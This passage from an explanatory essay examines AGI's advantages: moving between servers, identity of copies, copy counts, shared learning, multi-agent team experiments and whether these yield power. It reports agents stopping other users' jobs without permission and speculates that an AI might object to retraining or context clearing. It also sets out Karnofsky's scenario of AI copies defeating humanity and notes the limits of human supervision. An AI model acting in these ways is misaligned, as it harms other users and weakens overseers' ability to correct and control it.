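The software has to match too. A guide to running Kimi K3 across several servers requires each server to have the same version of the weights, the same software, eight chips and a fast network. The cache format depends on both the model and the program that runs it. vLLM's own version of V4 is written mainly for Nvidia chips, and separate projects adapt it to other makers' hardware. An operator who wanted to move the bookkeeper to a different kind of chip might have to send the text and rebuild the cache from it.

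A move can also fail if the AI still depends on its old computer. Clark and colleagues explain that earlier attempts to move single programs often failed because the program still needed files or connections on the computer it had left. If that computer went down, so did the program. Similarly, an AI that has moved to Sydney but still has to consult a database in Frankfurt is vulnerable to failures there, and it will get its answers more slowly than before.

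Moving the AI may also require permission. The company's contract may forbid moving its accounts out of Germany, and the bank may block logins from a new location. Governments can also restrict the hardware. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Anyone in most countries can download V4-Pro's weights, but a rule like this affects where there are chips to run them. An AI that tried to copy itself without permission would need the same hardware, power and access, and people could cut off any of these.

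### What moving adds for someone who can work remotely

For most office work, being able to move between computers gives an AI hardly any advantage over a person with an internet connection. A bookkeeper in Frankfurt can already do the accounts of a company in Sydney from a laptop, and an AI can also do them remotely, without moving to a computer in Sydney.

An AI's ability to move between computers matters more when signal delays are a problem. A signal from Frankfurt to Sydney and back takes at least about 0.15 seconds, which is a nuisance for someone steering a robot arm by video. A round trip between Earth and Mars takes about 6 to 45 minutes, so nobody on Earth can react in time to stop a rover from tipping over. An AI on Mars could, if someone had sent a powerful enough computer there.

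Being able to move an AI to another computer also protects against breakdowns. If its computer fails, an operator who keeps daily backups can restore the AI on another one, losing at most a day of its work, and the replacement needs no training. When an experienced bookkeeper dies, a large company can limit the damage with written procedures, second offices and deputies, but it can't recover the knowledge that person never wrote down.

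### Is it the same mind?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller's body, destroys it and sends the information by radio to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the scanner. Some people consider this a fast way to travel, while others think the traveller died and the replica is somebody else with the traveller's memories.

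Parfit then changed the story so that the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, but with a damaged heart and only a few days to live. The traveller can talk to the replica on Mars. Few people in that position would feel that they were going to live on as the replica. Yet the replica is exactly as it was in the first story, so it seems odd that whether it is the same person as the traveller should depend on what happened to a body on another planet.

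The difficulty is worse when there are two copies. If the Frankfurt bookkeeper were the same individual as both the Sydney copy and a copy in Toronto, the two copies would have to be the same individual as each other. But by the afternoon they have read different emails and disagree about an invoice. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is having the right psychological connections to someone in the future, such as shared memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. Two people can have these connections to you at once.

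In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked what would happen if someone gradually replaced a brain with computer parts, say 1% a month. He found it hard to believe that the person would disappear at some point, and thought this the safest way to upload a mind. But if gradual replacement preserves the person, it is hard to say why replacing the brain in an hour, or all at once, wouldn't. An equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion. If a scan leaves the original brain intact, the upload seems to be someone else, and destroying the brain afterwards can hardly turn the upload into the original person.

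Uploading a person starts with one body and one stream of memories, so people at least agree on what they hope to preserve. With a language model, it isn't clear what the mind is. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the candidates Chalmers has considered more recently: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" spread over many machines, and a thread that connects the stages of a conversation.

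Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory, rather than to the model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* illustrates this with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers in several places may keep track of the cart, but the customer still has one cart with the same books in it. On this view, the bookkeeper survives the move to Sydney because its conversation continues there. Congdon considers the search for the right physical or virtual object a dead end.

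Other philosophers give more weight to character. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses one account in which changing the model ends the virtual instance, even if the user's conversation continues. It also describes two ways of counting minds by persona. One counts each stretch of a single run with a stable persona as a possible mind, and the other groups all runs of the same model that show that persona. The paper cites another proposal with six coherent ways to define an AI's self: its weights, one instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, or a whole system including its software and surroundings.

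The main views give different answers in cases that come up every day.

| Case | If the AI is its weights | If it is a virtual instance | If it is a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job moves to other chips | Same | Same | Same |
| A new conversation starts with the same model | Same | Different | Same, if the character is stable |
| A new model takes over the conversation | Different | Different | Depends on how similarly it behaves |
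| One run branches into two | Same | Two with a shared past | Same at first, but the two may drift apart |

### Which answers matter for forecasts

Most of this doesn't affect how much work gets done. The Sydney bookkeeper produces the same accounts whether it is the one from Frankfurt or a perfect replica. Someone predicting how capable AI systems will be can look at which files arrived without settling Parfit's question.

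People make mistakes when they say "the AI" without deciding whether they mean the weights or a single instance. Suppose one instance spends a month learning how a client likes its reports. That instance has learned a lot, but the weights have not changed. A forecaster who switches between the two meanings might conclude that millions of copies automatically know whatever any one of them has learned, which would greatly exaggerate what current systems can do.

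An AI's view of what it is could also affect how it behaves, whether or not that view is right. If its training led it to identify with its weights, it might accept an operator ending a conversation but object to retraining. If it identified with the conversation, it might object to having its context cleared. Two branches might cooperate because each regarded the other as itself, or they might compete for the only free computer. Researchers would have to test how a particular model behaves, because they can't predict it from philosophical arguments about identity.

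An operator needs to know whether safety tests run in Frankfurt still apply to the system in Sydney. Another account in *This Is So Claude!* treats AI systems as artifacts and ties their identity to how far people can trust them in given circumstances, whatever hardware they run on. By that standard, copying the weights perfectly isn't enough. If the Sydney computer stores them at lower precision, or gives the bookkeeper access to a bank account it couldn't use before, the operator should test the system again.

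Whether a copy is the same mind as the original matters most for ethics. If an operator copies the AI bookkeeper, lets the second copy work for an hour and then deletes it, has someone died or only forgotten an hour? The answer would affect a forecast only if laws or company rules made such deletions harder.

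## Many copies working and learning together

If one AI bookkeeper does good work, its operator can start more copies wherever there are free chips. Whether a thousand copies are worth a thousand times as much as one depends on how well they share what they learn and work together.

### How many copies could run

The basic calculation is a division:

number of copies = computing power available × share used for copies ÷ computing power each copy needs

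*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) estimates how many "digital minds" the world's AI chips could run. It defines these as AI systems that seem like candidates for moral concern because they have enough traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. In its moderate scenario, the chips can do 6.2 × 10^23 arithmetic operations a second by 2030. If 0.01% of that capacity runs digital minds and each needs 10^15 operations a second, which is one estimate for the human brain, the chips could run about 60,000. If the share is 0.1% and each mind needs only as much as a model with 7 billion parameters processing 100 tokens a second, they could run about 400 million. For 2050, the same assumptions give between 3 million and 20 billion.

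Most of this range comes from uncertainty about how much computing power one mind needs, with estimates varying by a factor of about 700. The shares of chips are small because much AI work may not need a personality or lasting goals. An AGI that could do most office work would probably get a much bigger share. With 10% of the chips, and each mind using the brain's 10^15 operations per second, about 60 million minds could run in 2030.

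OpenAI's chips could in theory run almost 700 million copies of DeepSeek's V4-Pro at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which makes 3.4 × 10^21 in total. V4-Pro needs about 10^11 operations per token, two for each of the 49 billion parameters it uses, so each copy would need about 5 × 10^12 operations a second.

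Memory limits the number of instances to far fewer. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory. All the instances on a server can share one copy of V4-Pro's weights, which takes up 0.8 terabytes, but each instance needs about 5 gigabytes of its own for the cache of a full million-token context. That leaves room for about 300 instances per server. OpenAI's computing power equals roughly 94,000 such servers, which could hold 28 million instances. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) also estimates tens of millions, but only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could do at the time.

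An operator can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6% of its computing power. Hardware could serve more copies than it can run at once, because many would be idle most of the time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, so the hardware for one continuously active copy could serve up to 28 virtual friends.

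### Falling costs and longer thinking

Genewein and colleagues expect these numbers to grow quickly. Each year over the past decade, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 and spending on hardware by a factor of about 2.5, while better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". If that continued for ten years, a developer could run 10 billion instances for every one it can run today.

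Even if spending stopped growing, the other two factors would cut the cost of a fixed workload by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten. The prices companies charge for a given benchmark score have fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, partly because of competition.

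All this assumes that the trends continue. In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's raw computing power grows 47-fold between 2025 and 2030, while Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and spending would give about 740-fold. The fall in cost applies to work that today's AI can already do, and more capable models may need much more computation.

Toby Ord develops that last point in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. But developers have increasingly improved results by letting models reason for longer. If a new model needs 100 times as much computation per task, chips that could have run a million copies can run only 10,000. The first human-level systems might even cost more to run than hiring people to do the same work.

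If costs fall fourfold each year, it would take a little over three years to offset a hundredfold increase in thinking. Ord's argument therefore matters most in the first years of AGI. It also matters more for some jobs than others. An operator can use 1,000 times as much computation on a hard mathematical problem as on a routine one, so there might be millions of copies doing bookkeeping but only thousands doing research.

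Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that as long as digital workers earn more than their hardware costs, their owners can keep using the earnings to buy hardware for more of them, until some other resource runs short.

### How copies pool what they learn

During training, copies of a model can learn from different data and combine the results. For example, the network that illustrated catastrophic forgetting has two weights and outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Two copies of it start with both weights at 1. Each gets a different training example and computes a weight change that would halve its error on that example.

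| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Right answer | 3 | 5 |
| The copy's answer | 1 | 1 |
| Change to *w*₁ | +1 | 0 |
| Change to *w*₂ | 0 | +2 |

The copies then average their changes, which gives +0.5 for *w*₁ and +1 for *w*₂, and both adopt the new weights of 1.5 and 2. Copy A now answers 2 on copy B's example, which it has never seen. This is closer to the right answer than the 1 it would have given before. If they repeat these steps, the weights approach 3 and 5, and both copies get both examples right. Trinity Large's training run combined its chips' work in much the same way about 139,000 times.

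Averaging works badly when the lessons conflict. If both copies had the same inputs but the right answers were 3 for one and 5 for the other, the weights would end up producing 4, which is wrong for both. Similarly, one client might want its AI bookkeeper to record train tickets as marketing, while another wants them under overheads. Copies can pool these lessons only if the input identifies the client.

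### A trillion bits against a hundred

Geoffrey Hinton considers this kind of sharing one of the biggest advantages of digital minds. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* quotes him as saying in 2023, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." In lectures, Hinton has said that copies of a model with a trillion weights can share roughly a trillion bits in one exchange, while a person's sentence carries about 100 bits, a ratio of about ten billion to one.

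But the number of bits sent is a poor measure of the knowledge gained. Each early step of Trinity Large's training used about 100 million tokens, which hold about 480 million bits of information at 4.8 characters per token and one bit per character. The resulting change to the model's 400 billion weights takes up 6.4 trillion bits at 16 bits per weight. The chips compute that change from the text, so it can't contain more information about the world than the text does, and more than 99.99% of the bits are redundant.

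The model retains even less. If Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for a model this large, the finished weights can store about 1.4 trillion bits. That averages roughly 10 million bits per step over the whole run, or 100,000 of Hinton's sentences. The advantage is still very large, though 100,000 times smaller than Hinton's figures suggest. The copies mainly save work, since each one benefits from 100 million tokens without processing them all.

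A 100-bit sentence can also teach a copy something that it might need many examples to learn through its weights. Once told "This supplier bills in dollars", the copy can get every later invoice from that supplier right. Copies can also communicate in text faster than people can talk, because they read much faster.

### Averaging less often, merging and distilling

Copies can train for many steps before exchanging changes. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of chips each train a copy alone for 500 steps before averaging the results. The final model was about as good as one trained with constant exchanges, but its training needed 500 times less communication. This makes it much easier to train one model in several distant data centres.

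Developers can also combine copies that have trained separately for much longer, which they call model merging. Suppose one copy has specialized in tax and another in payroll. A simple method adds part of each copy's changes to the original weights:

merged weights = original + *a* × (tax copy − original) + *b* × (payroll copy − original)

The developer tries different values of *a* and *b* and keeps the combination that does best on a test. This requires no further training, but each copy's changes may damage the other's skills.

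Merging usually fails for models that didn't start from the same weights. For example, two models might each have one unit that recognizes invoices and one that recognizes receipts, but in opposite positions. Averaging their weights would produce two units that each respond weakly to both. Two unrelated models may therefore have learned much the same things and still be impossible to merge, a bit like Hinton's two analog chips.

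Distillation avoids this problem by training one model on another's outputs. Forethought gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A network quickly suggested good moves, and a search program used it thousands of times to look many moves ahead. The network with the search played 25,000 games against itself, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected. The improved network could guide a better search, so DeepMind repeated the process. A company might similarly let many copies spend hours on hard problems, then train the next model to reach their answers faster. However, the next model learns only what the chosen examples show, and it can also learn the copies' mistakes.

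Copies can also share the notes they use to keep lessons from one session to the next. When one copy writes a note, every other copy can read it a second later, and an accountant can check or delete it. A mistaken note spreads just as quickly, but it is much easier to remove than a mistake in the model's weights.

### What copies share today

Hinton's remark is true of copies in training, but not of the copies that customers use, whose weights stay fixed. Teams of AI agents mostly communicate in text. In the system built for the experiments in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents can send messages and work on the same files, but they don't share their reasoning or conversation history. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) note in *Worse Together* that coding tools now come with teams of agents that share a task list and message each other. They also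 note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

Adding agents doesn't always help. Paliskara and colleagues cite research in which a single agent often did as well as a group of agents running the same model. Another study covered 260 configurations and found that coordination reduced accuracy on tasks where each step depends on the one before.

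### A company made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagines how far copying and sharing could go if AGI could do basically anything a person can. Patel, who developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is only 25% sure that it roughly describes how such firms would work.

A company today has to find, hire and train good people one at a time. An automated company could spend heavily to train a single outstanding engineer and then run a million copies. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and give each copy a different project. In Patel's example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. They review all the code and conduct every negotiation according to one plan. A central "mega-Sundar" learns from everything the copies see and sends out new specialized copies.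 Google might spend $100 billion a year on this central AI, because a single good decision could be worth billions.

Successful companies could then reproduce. Patel borrows an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations haven't copied themselves and taken over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, whom nobody can copy. An automated firm could copy its staff, procedures and way of making decisions.

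Copying a team is already easy. Srinivasan's system defines each agent's role, instructions, tools and contacts in a single file, so anyone with enough chips could create a thousand identical teams by running that file a thousand times. The central mind is much more speculative, because it would need continual learning, which Patel himself considers unsolved.

The central mind could also retain very little of what its copies wrote. If a million copies each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce 4.3 trillion tokens a day, or about 21 trillion bits at the usual estimate of one bit per character. V4-Pro's weights, which could store roughly 5.8 trillion bits, would be full in less than seven hours. Much of the text would be repetitive, and the company could keep all of it on disks. But Patel's claim that the firm would perfectly preserve every bit of its workers' tacit knowledge can't be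 right for a central mind close to the size of today's models.

In a footnote, Patel suggests that the copies may do better to communicate in a limited number of tokens than to exchange their full internal states, because summarizing forces the sender to work out what matters.

### The same mistakes and the same ideas

A second opinion is useful only if the second person might notice what the first missed. If three accountants each miss a certain kind of fraud 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. Three copies of an AI accountant that all miss it for the same reason are no better at catching it than one copy.

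Statisticians can calculate how many independent opinions a group is worth. Suppose *n* copies each estimate next year's sales, and *r* is the correlation between any two copies' errors. Their average is as accurate as that of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. If *r* is 0.5, a million copies are worth two.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. Copies of a single model presumably share more of their mistakes. Their ideas may also be too similar for a company that wants a thousand different proposals.

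Copies of a model can give different answers to the same question, because the software picks each token partly at random. This makes running many copies useful when answers are easy to check. If each attempt at a proof has an independent 1% chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 99.996% chance of at least one success. But if the proof needs an idea that the model never produces, more attempts won't help.

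Similar minds can also get in each other's way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each agent in a group of 16 one job to run on either of two simulated servers. Server A could handle six jobs per round and server B two. In one version, the agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 agents first chose A, which turned ten away. Those ten then moved to B, and the eight that B turned away went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the agents couldn't see these counts, most of the rejected agents tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

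In another version, server A had failed and recovered, and nine agents with unfinished jobs learned that one request to A had succeeded. Together they could complete at most eight jobs, six on A and two on B. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents knew that the recovery would last, all nine chose A every time, so A completed six jobs and B completed none. Each agent had a two-in-three chance of success, but any one of them could have guaranteed its own success by choosing B instead. All five models tested left some capacity unused after learning that a request had succeeded.

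Giving each agent a different number, with no explanation, spread the requests better for two of the models. Each agent's only goal was to finish its own job, and a simple program could have assigned the agents to servers. Still, the experiment shows that giving every copy the same correct information can make a group less efficient.

### Teams with one goal

Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that human organisations waste a lot of effort because their members want different things, and that a group of copies with a common goal would avoid such coordination problems. Srinivasan and colleagues tested something close to this, using teams in which every agent ran on the same model and had the same task.

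In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to either exceed the cost limit or leave more patients with sepsis untreated.

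The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. The manager split the work into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't message each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

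In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task were therefore a poor predictor of how its teams would behave on another.

The main problem in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and notice that it was missing patients. Those that did notice were less likely to fix it, often because the fault was outside their assigned part. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task.

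Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some of the models. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write a safety document and give one programmer authority to fix any part of the program. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the single agent's level or slightly above it.

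These teams may have been just as competent as a single agent. A program that treats fewer patients costs less, so the teams had partly made a different trade-off between the two goals. The researchers also imposed a rigid division of labour and tested only Anthropic's models. But the experiments show that agents can share a model and a goal and still neglect something a single agent would have dealt with.

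### One agent for each person

Copies of a model often won't have the same goal, because they work for different people. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that served every user with teams that had one agent per user. They used 77 scenarios in which the users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The table shows how close two of the models came to the best possible result when the agents in a team could message each other. For the clinic, it shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost that slot got a new one.

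| Task | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent clinic appointments | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Opus 5 teams sharing a computing budget reached only 7% of the best possible result when their agents couldn't communicate at all. But in the clinic, where all the agents could read the same patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages.

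Larger teams often did less. In the computing task, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents instead interfered with other users, stopping or cutting back their jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did this.

Missing information explained only some of the failures. In one version of the clinic task, each patient's details arrived over several calls. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5 missed the deadline, the agent handling the patient had all the relevant facts when it last acted but hadn't made the booking.

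Better organisation helped a great deal here too. With four or eight users, Claude teams did better than the single agent when a leader was told to put the most valuable jobs first. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking and following up raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with the single agent's ordinary score of 84.3%.

### Do copies avoid coordination problems?

Bostrom was right that a shared goal removes some conflicts. An AI bookkeeper whose only goal is accurate accounts has no reason to hide a mistake to protect its career. But copying a model's weights doesn't guarantee a shared goal, because each copy's instructions also shape what it tries to do. Even copies that share a goal still have to divide the work, pass on information and decide who is responsible for the result.

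Human groups have the same difficulties. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffusion of responsibility from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Neither they nor Paliskara's team compared AI teams with human teams, so copies may still coordinate better than most human organisations.

The best argument for copies is that they need to find a solution only once. When a hospital finds that its wards need a safety lead, it has to appoint and train someone on each ward. An AI company that finds a good arrangement can copy the whole team, including its leader and its rules. It would still have to find arrangements that work at a much larger scale, since the largest teams in these studies had 52 agents and Patel's firm would have millions.

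## Do these advantages add up to great power?

A company that ran a million copies of an AGI might still be unable to build a railway, because it would also need land, steel and government permission. Whether the abilities described so far would make an AGI powerful depends on how much of what people try to achieve consists of reading, remembering and thinking.

### Capability and power

A system's capability is what it can do, such as passing an exam or designing a bridge, when it has everything it needs. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world despite obstacles, including opposition from other people. An engineer in prison is still capable of designing bridges but has almost no power to get one built. Conversely, a king with ordinary capabilities may have great power.

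In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor treat power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that human power comes from tools rather than raw intelligence, since human brains have changed little in the past 10,000 years, but people can now move mountains and warm the planet. Kalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, thinks this distinction between intelligence and power is central to the dispute over AI risk. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable system will be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and rules can prevent greater capability from bringing greater power.

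Power also depends on what everyone else has. If every firm in an industry gets the same AI accountant, they all save money, but none gains an advantage over the others. The power may also belong to somebody other than the AI, just as the profits from a bank's trading software go to the bank. "AGI would be very powerful" could therefore mean that the AGI would get its own way, or that whoever controlled it would.

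### The argument

The argument that AGI would be very powerful has five steps:

1. An AGI would read faster, store more, work in more languages, and copy and share what it learned.
2. These advantages reinforce one another.
3. What mainly limits human achievement is a lack of knowledge and skilled thinking.
4. An AGI could therefore outdo large organisations.
5. Outdoing them would bring economic, scientific or political power.

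The evidence for the advantages is fairly good, with exceptions such as lasting learning and languages with little text. The other steps in the argument are mostly claims about how the world works, and no AI benchmark tests them.

In a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher calls the claim that AI would have decisive advantages over people the Decisive Advantage Thesis, and shows that two bigger arguments depend on it. The first is I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a still better machine, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". This works only if the machine is better at the particular kinds of thinking that designing AI requires. The second is the argument that an AI with hostile goals would doom humanity. If the AI had no more means of acting on its goals than a hostile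 person has, it would be no worse than the dangers people already live with.

Danaher reviewed Sotala's list of advantages and found it a reasonably strong case for the thesis, but not quite enough to support either of the bigger arguments. The kind of advantage also matters. Knowing 400 languages, for example, would hardly help a machine design a better computer chip, but testing changes on thousands of copies of itself might help a lot.

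In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs not much cleverer than people could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together against it. He imagines that somebody builds an AI in about 2036 that can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and look for cheaper ways to run. Karnofsky compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

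The best-known version of this idea is Dario Amodei's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of AI instances that take in information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he asks what a national security adviser should make of a new country of 50 million such geniuses, which can take ten mental steps for every one that anyone else takes.

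Both writers assume AIs that are more able than a typical person. Each member of Amodei's country is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and Karnofsky's copies may have the skills of unusually well-paid scientists, engineers and traders. Large numbers only partly make up for less skill. In 1999, more than 50,000 people played a game of chess against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, choosing their moves by vote. Strong young players advised them, and they gave him a very hard game, but he still won. A country of 50 million typical people with perfect memories would be a formidable workforce, but it might not produce a single valuable new theorem. The first AGI would probably do better, since it is likely to be well above the median in mathematics and programming.

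### How the advantages combine

Some jobs need several of the advantages at once. Suppose a company wants to know whether any of its 40 foreign subsidiaries has paid bribes, and the evidence is somewhere in ten years of emails in 25 languages. A fast reader that knew only English would miss most of it. A person with translation software would have too much to read. A thousand copies of an AI that didn't share notes might each see one odd payment and dismiss it. An AI with all these abilities could notice that the same consultant appears in six countries under different spellings of one name.

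However, two advantages that remove the same obstacle don't multiply. If the company has one lawyer who can examine 20 suspicious payments a day, the lawyer will get through no more than 20 whether the AI finds 200 a day or 20,000. The AI could still help by choosing which 20 the lawyer sees, but this depends on its judgement rather than its reading speed.

Weaknesses can combine too, since copying and shared notes spread a model's mistakes as well as its knowledge. So the advantages do reinforce one another, but how much depends on the job.

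### People would have the same tools

An AGI's reading and memory would give it little advantage over people who used it. A historian with an AI that reads 20 languages, for example, can find what the AI can find. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which made the people who used it more powerful.

Human supervision works as long as it doesn't slow the AI down. A thousand copies that each write 50 tokens a second produce 50,000 tokens a second, and an average adult reads about five. Even reading around the clock, a supervisor could read only about one token in 10,000. The supervisor can read summaries instead, but then has to trust whoever writes them. A company that insisted on reading everything would give up most of the AI's speed and might lose customers to faster competitors.

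Genewein and colleagues also argue that faster computers benefit an AI more than they benefit people. People can use them to process more data, but an AI can also think faster. In chess, for example, a person and a program together could beat a program alone for some years after computers overtook the best human players, but today the person adds almost nothing.

Genewein's team considered defining superintelligence as a system that does no better with help from a large group of people than alone. They point out that even such a system would need people to say which results they found useful. Even if people contributed nothing to the work, they would still decide what to aim for, which matters a great deal for who has power.

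The objection that people would share the gains is strongest while AI needs frequent human judgement, and it gets weaker as people delegate more. Even if people did share the gains, the gains might go to only a few of them. If two companies and one government controlled all the copies of the AI, those three might become far more powerful than everyone else.

### If thinking were a thousand times faster

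The argument depends most on the claim that knowledge and skilled thinking are the main limits on achievement. Amdahl's law applies to projects as well as processors, because the rest of the work takes just as long however fast the thinking becomes. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments and trials. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the eight years shrink to about three days. The project still takes two years and three days, which is about five times as fast.

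| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

If thinking takes up 80% of the time a project needs, most of the benefit of faster thinking comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. Going from ten to a thousand times faster speeds up the project by only another 40%. For a pure mathematician, whose work is almost all thinking, a thousandfold speedup could turn a year's work into a morning's.

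This calculation assumes that the project stays the same. Sotala cites a reply to Amdahl by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. A drug company with fast AI researchers might similarly work on 500 drugs at once. Each would still take two years, but the company would finish many more if it could find enough laboratories and patients.

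### What else sets the pace

Economists ask which input is holding production back. An air force with more pilots than planes gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence, and lists five things that can limit what it achieves:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
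- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the need for consent.
- Physical laws can't be broken.

Extra intelligence can sometimes achieve little, as in forecasting a chaotic system. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately offsets about ten doublings, so the forecast stays useful for only about 20 more days. Thinking harder about the old measurements would add even less.

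Amodei nevertheless expects enormous progress, because he thinks intelligence can gradually find ways around most of these limits. In his view, roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times more often, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others and some will fail.

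By Amdahl's law, work cannot become ten times faster if more than a tenth of it is something other than thinking and that part doesn't speed up. Amodei's estimate therefore holds only if that part speeds up too. If thinking were 80% of the work and became 1,000 times faster, and everything else took half as long, biology as a whole would speed up about tenfold.

Better thinking could shorten clinical trials by producing more effective drugs. Amodei says trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and measuring such a small benefit reliably takes a huge study. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so if one drug needs 900 patients, a drug with three times the effect might need only 100. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID, which were highly effective,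 in about nine months.

Some readers thought Amodei was too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair question, but finding a shortcut can itself take a long time. Suppose an AI proposes a blood test to predict whether a drug slows ageing. To check it, researchers may have to follow some patients until they grow old.

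### What happened in 2026

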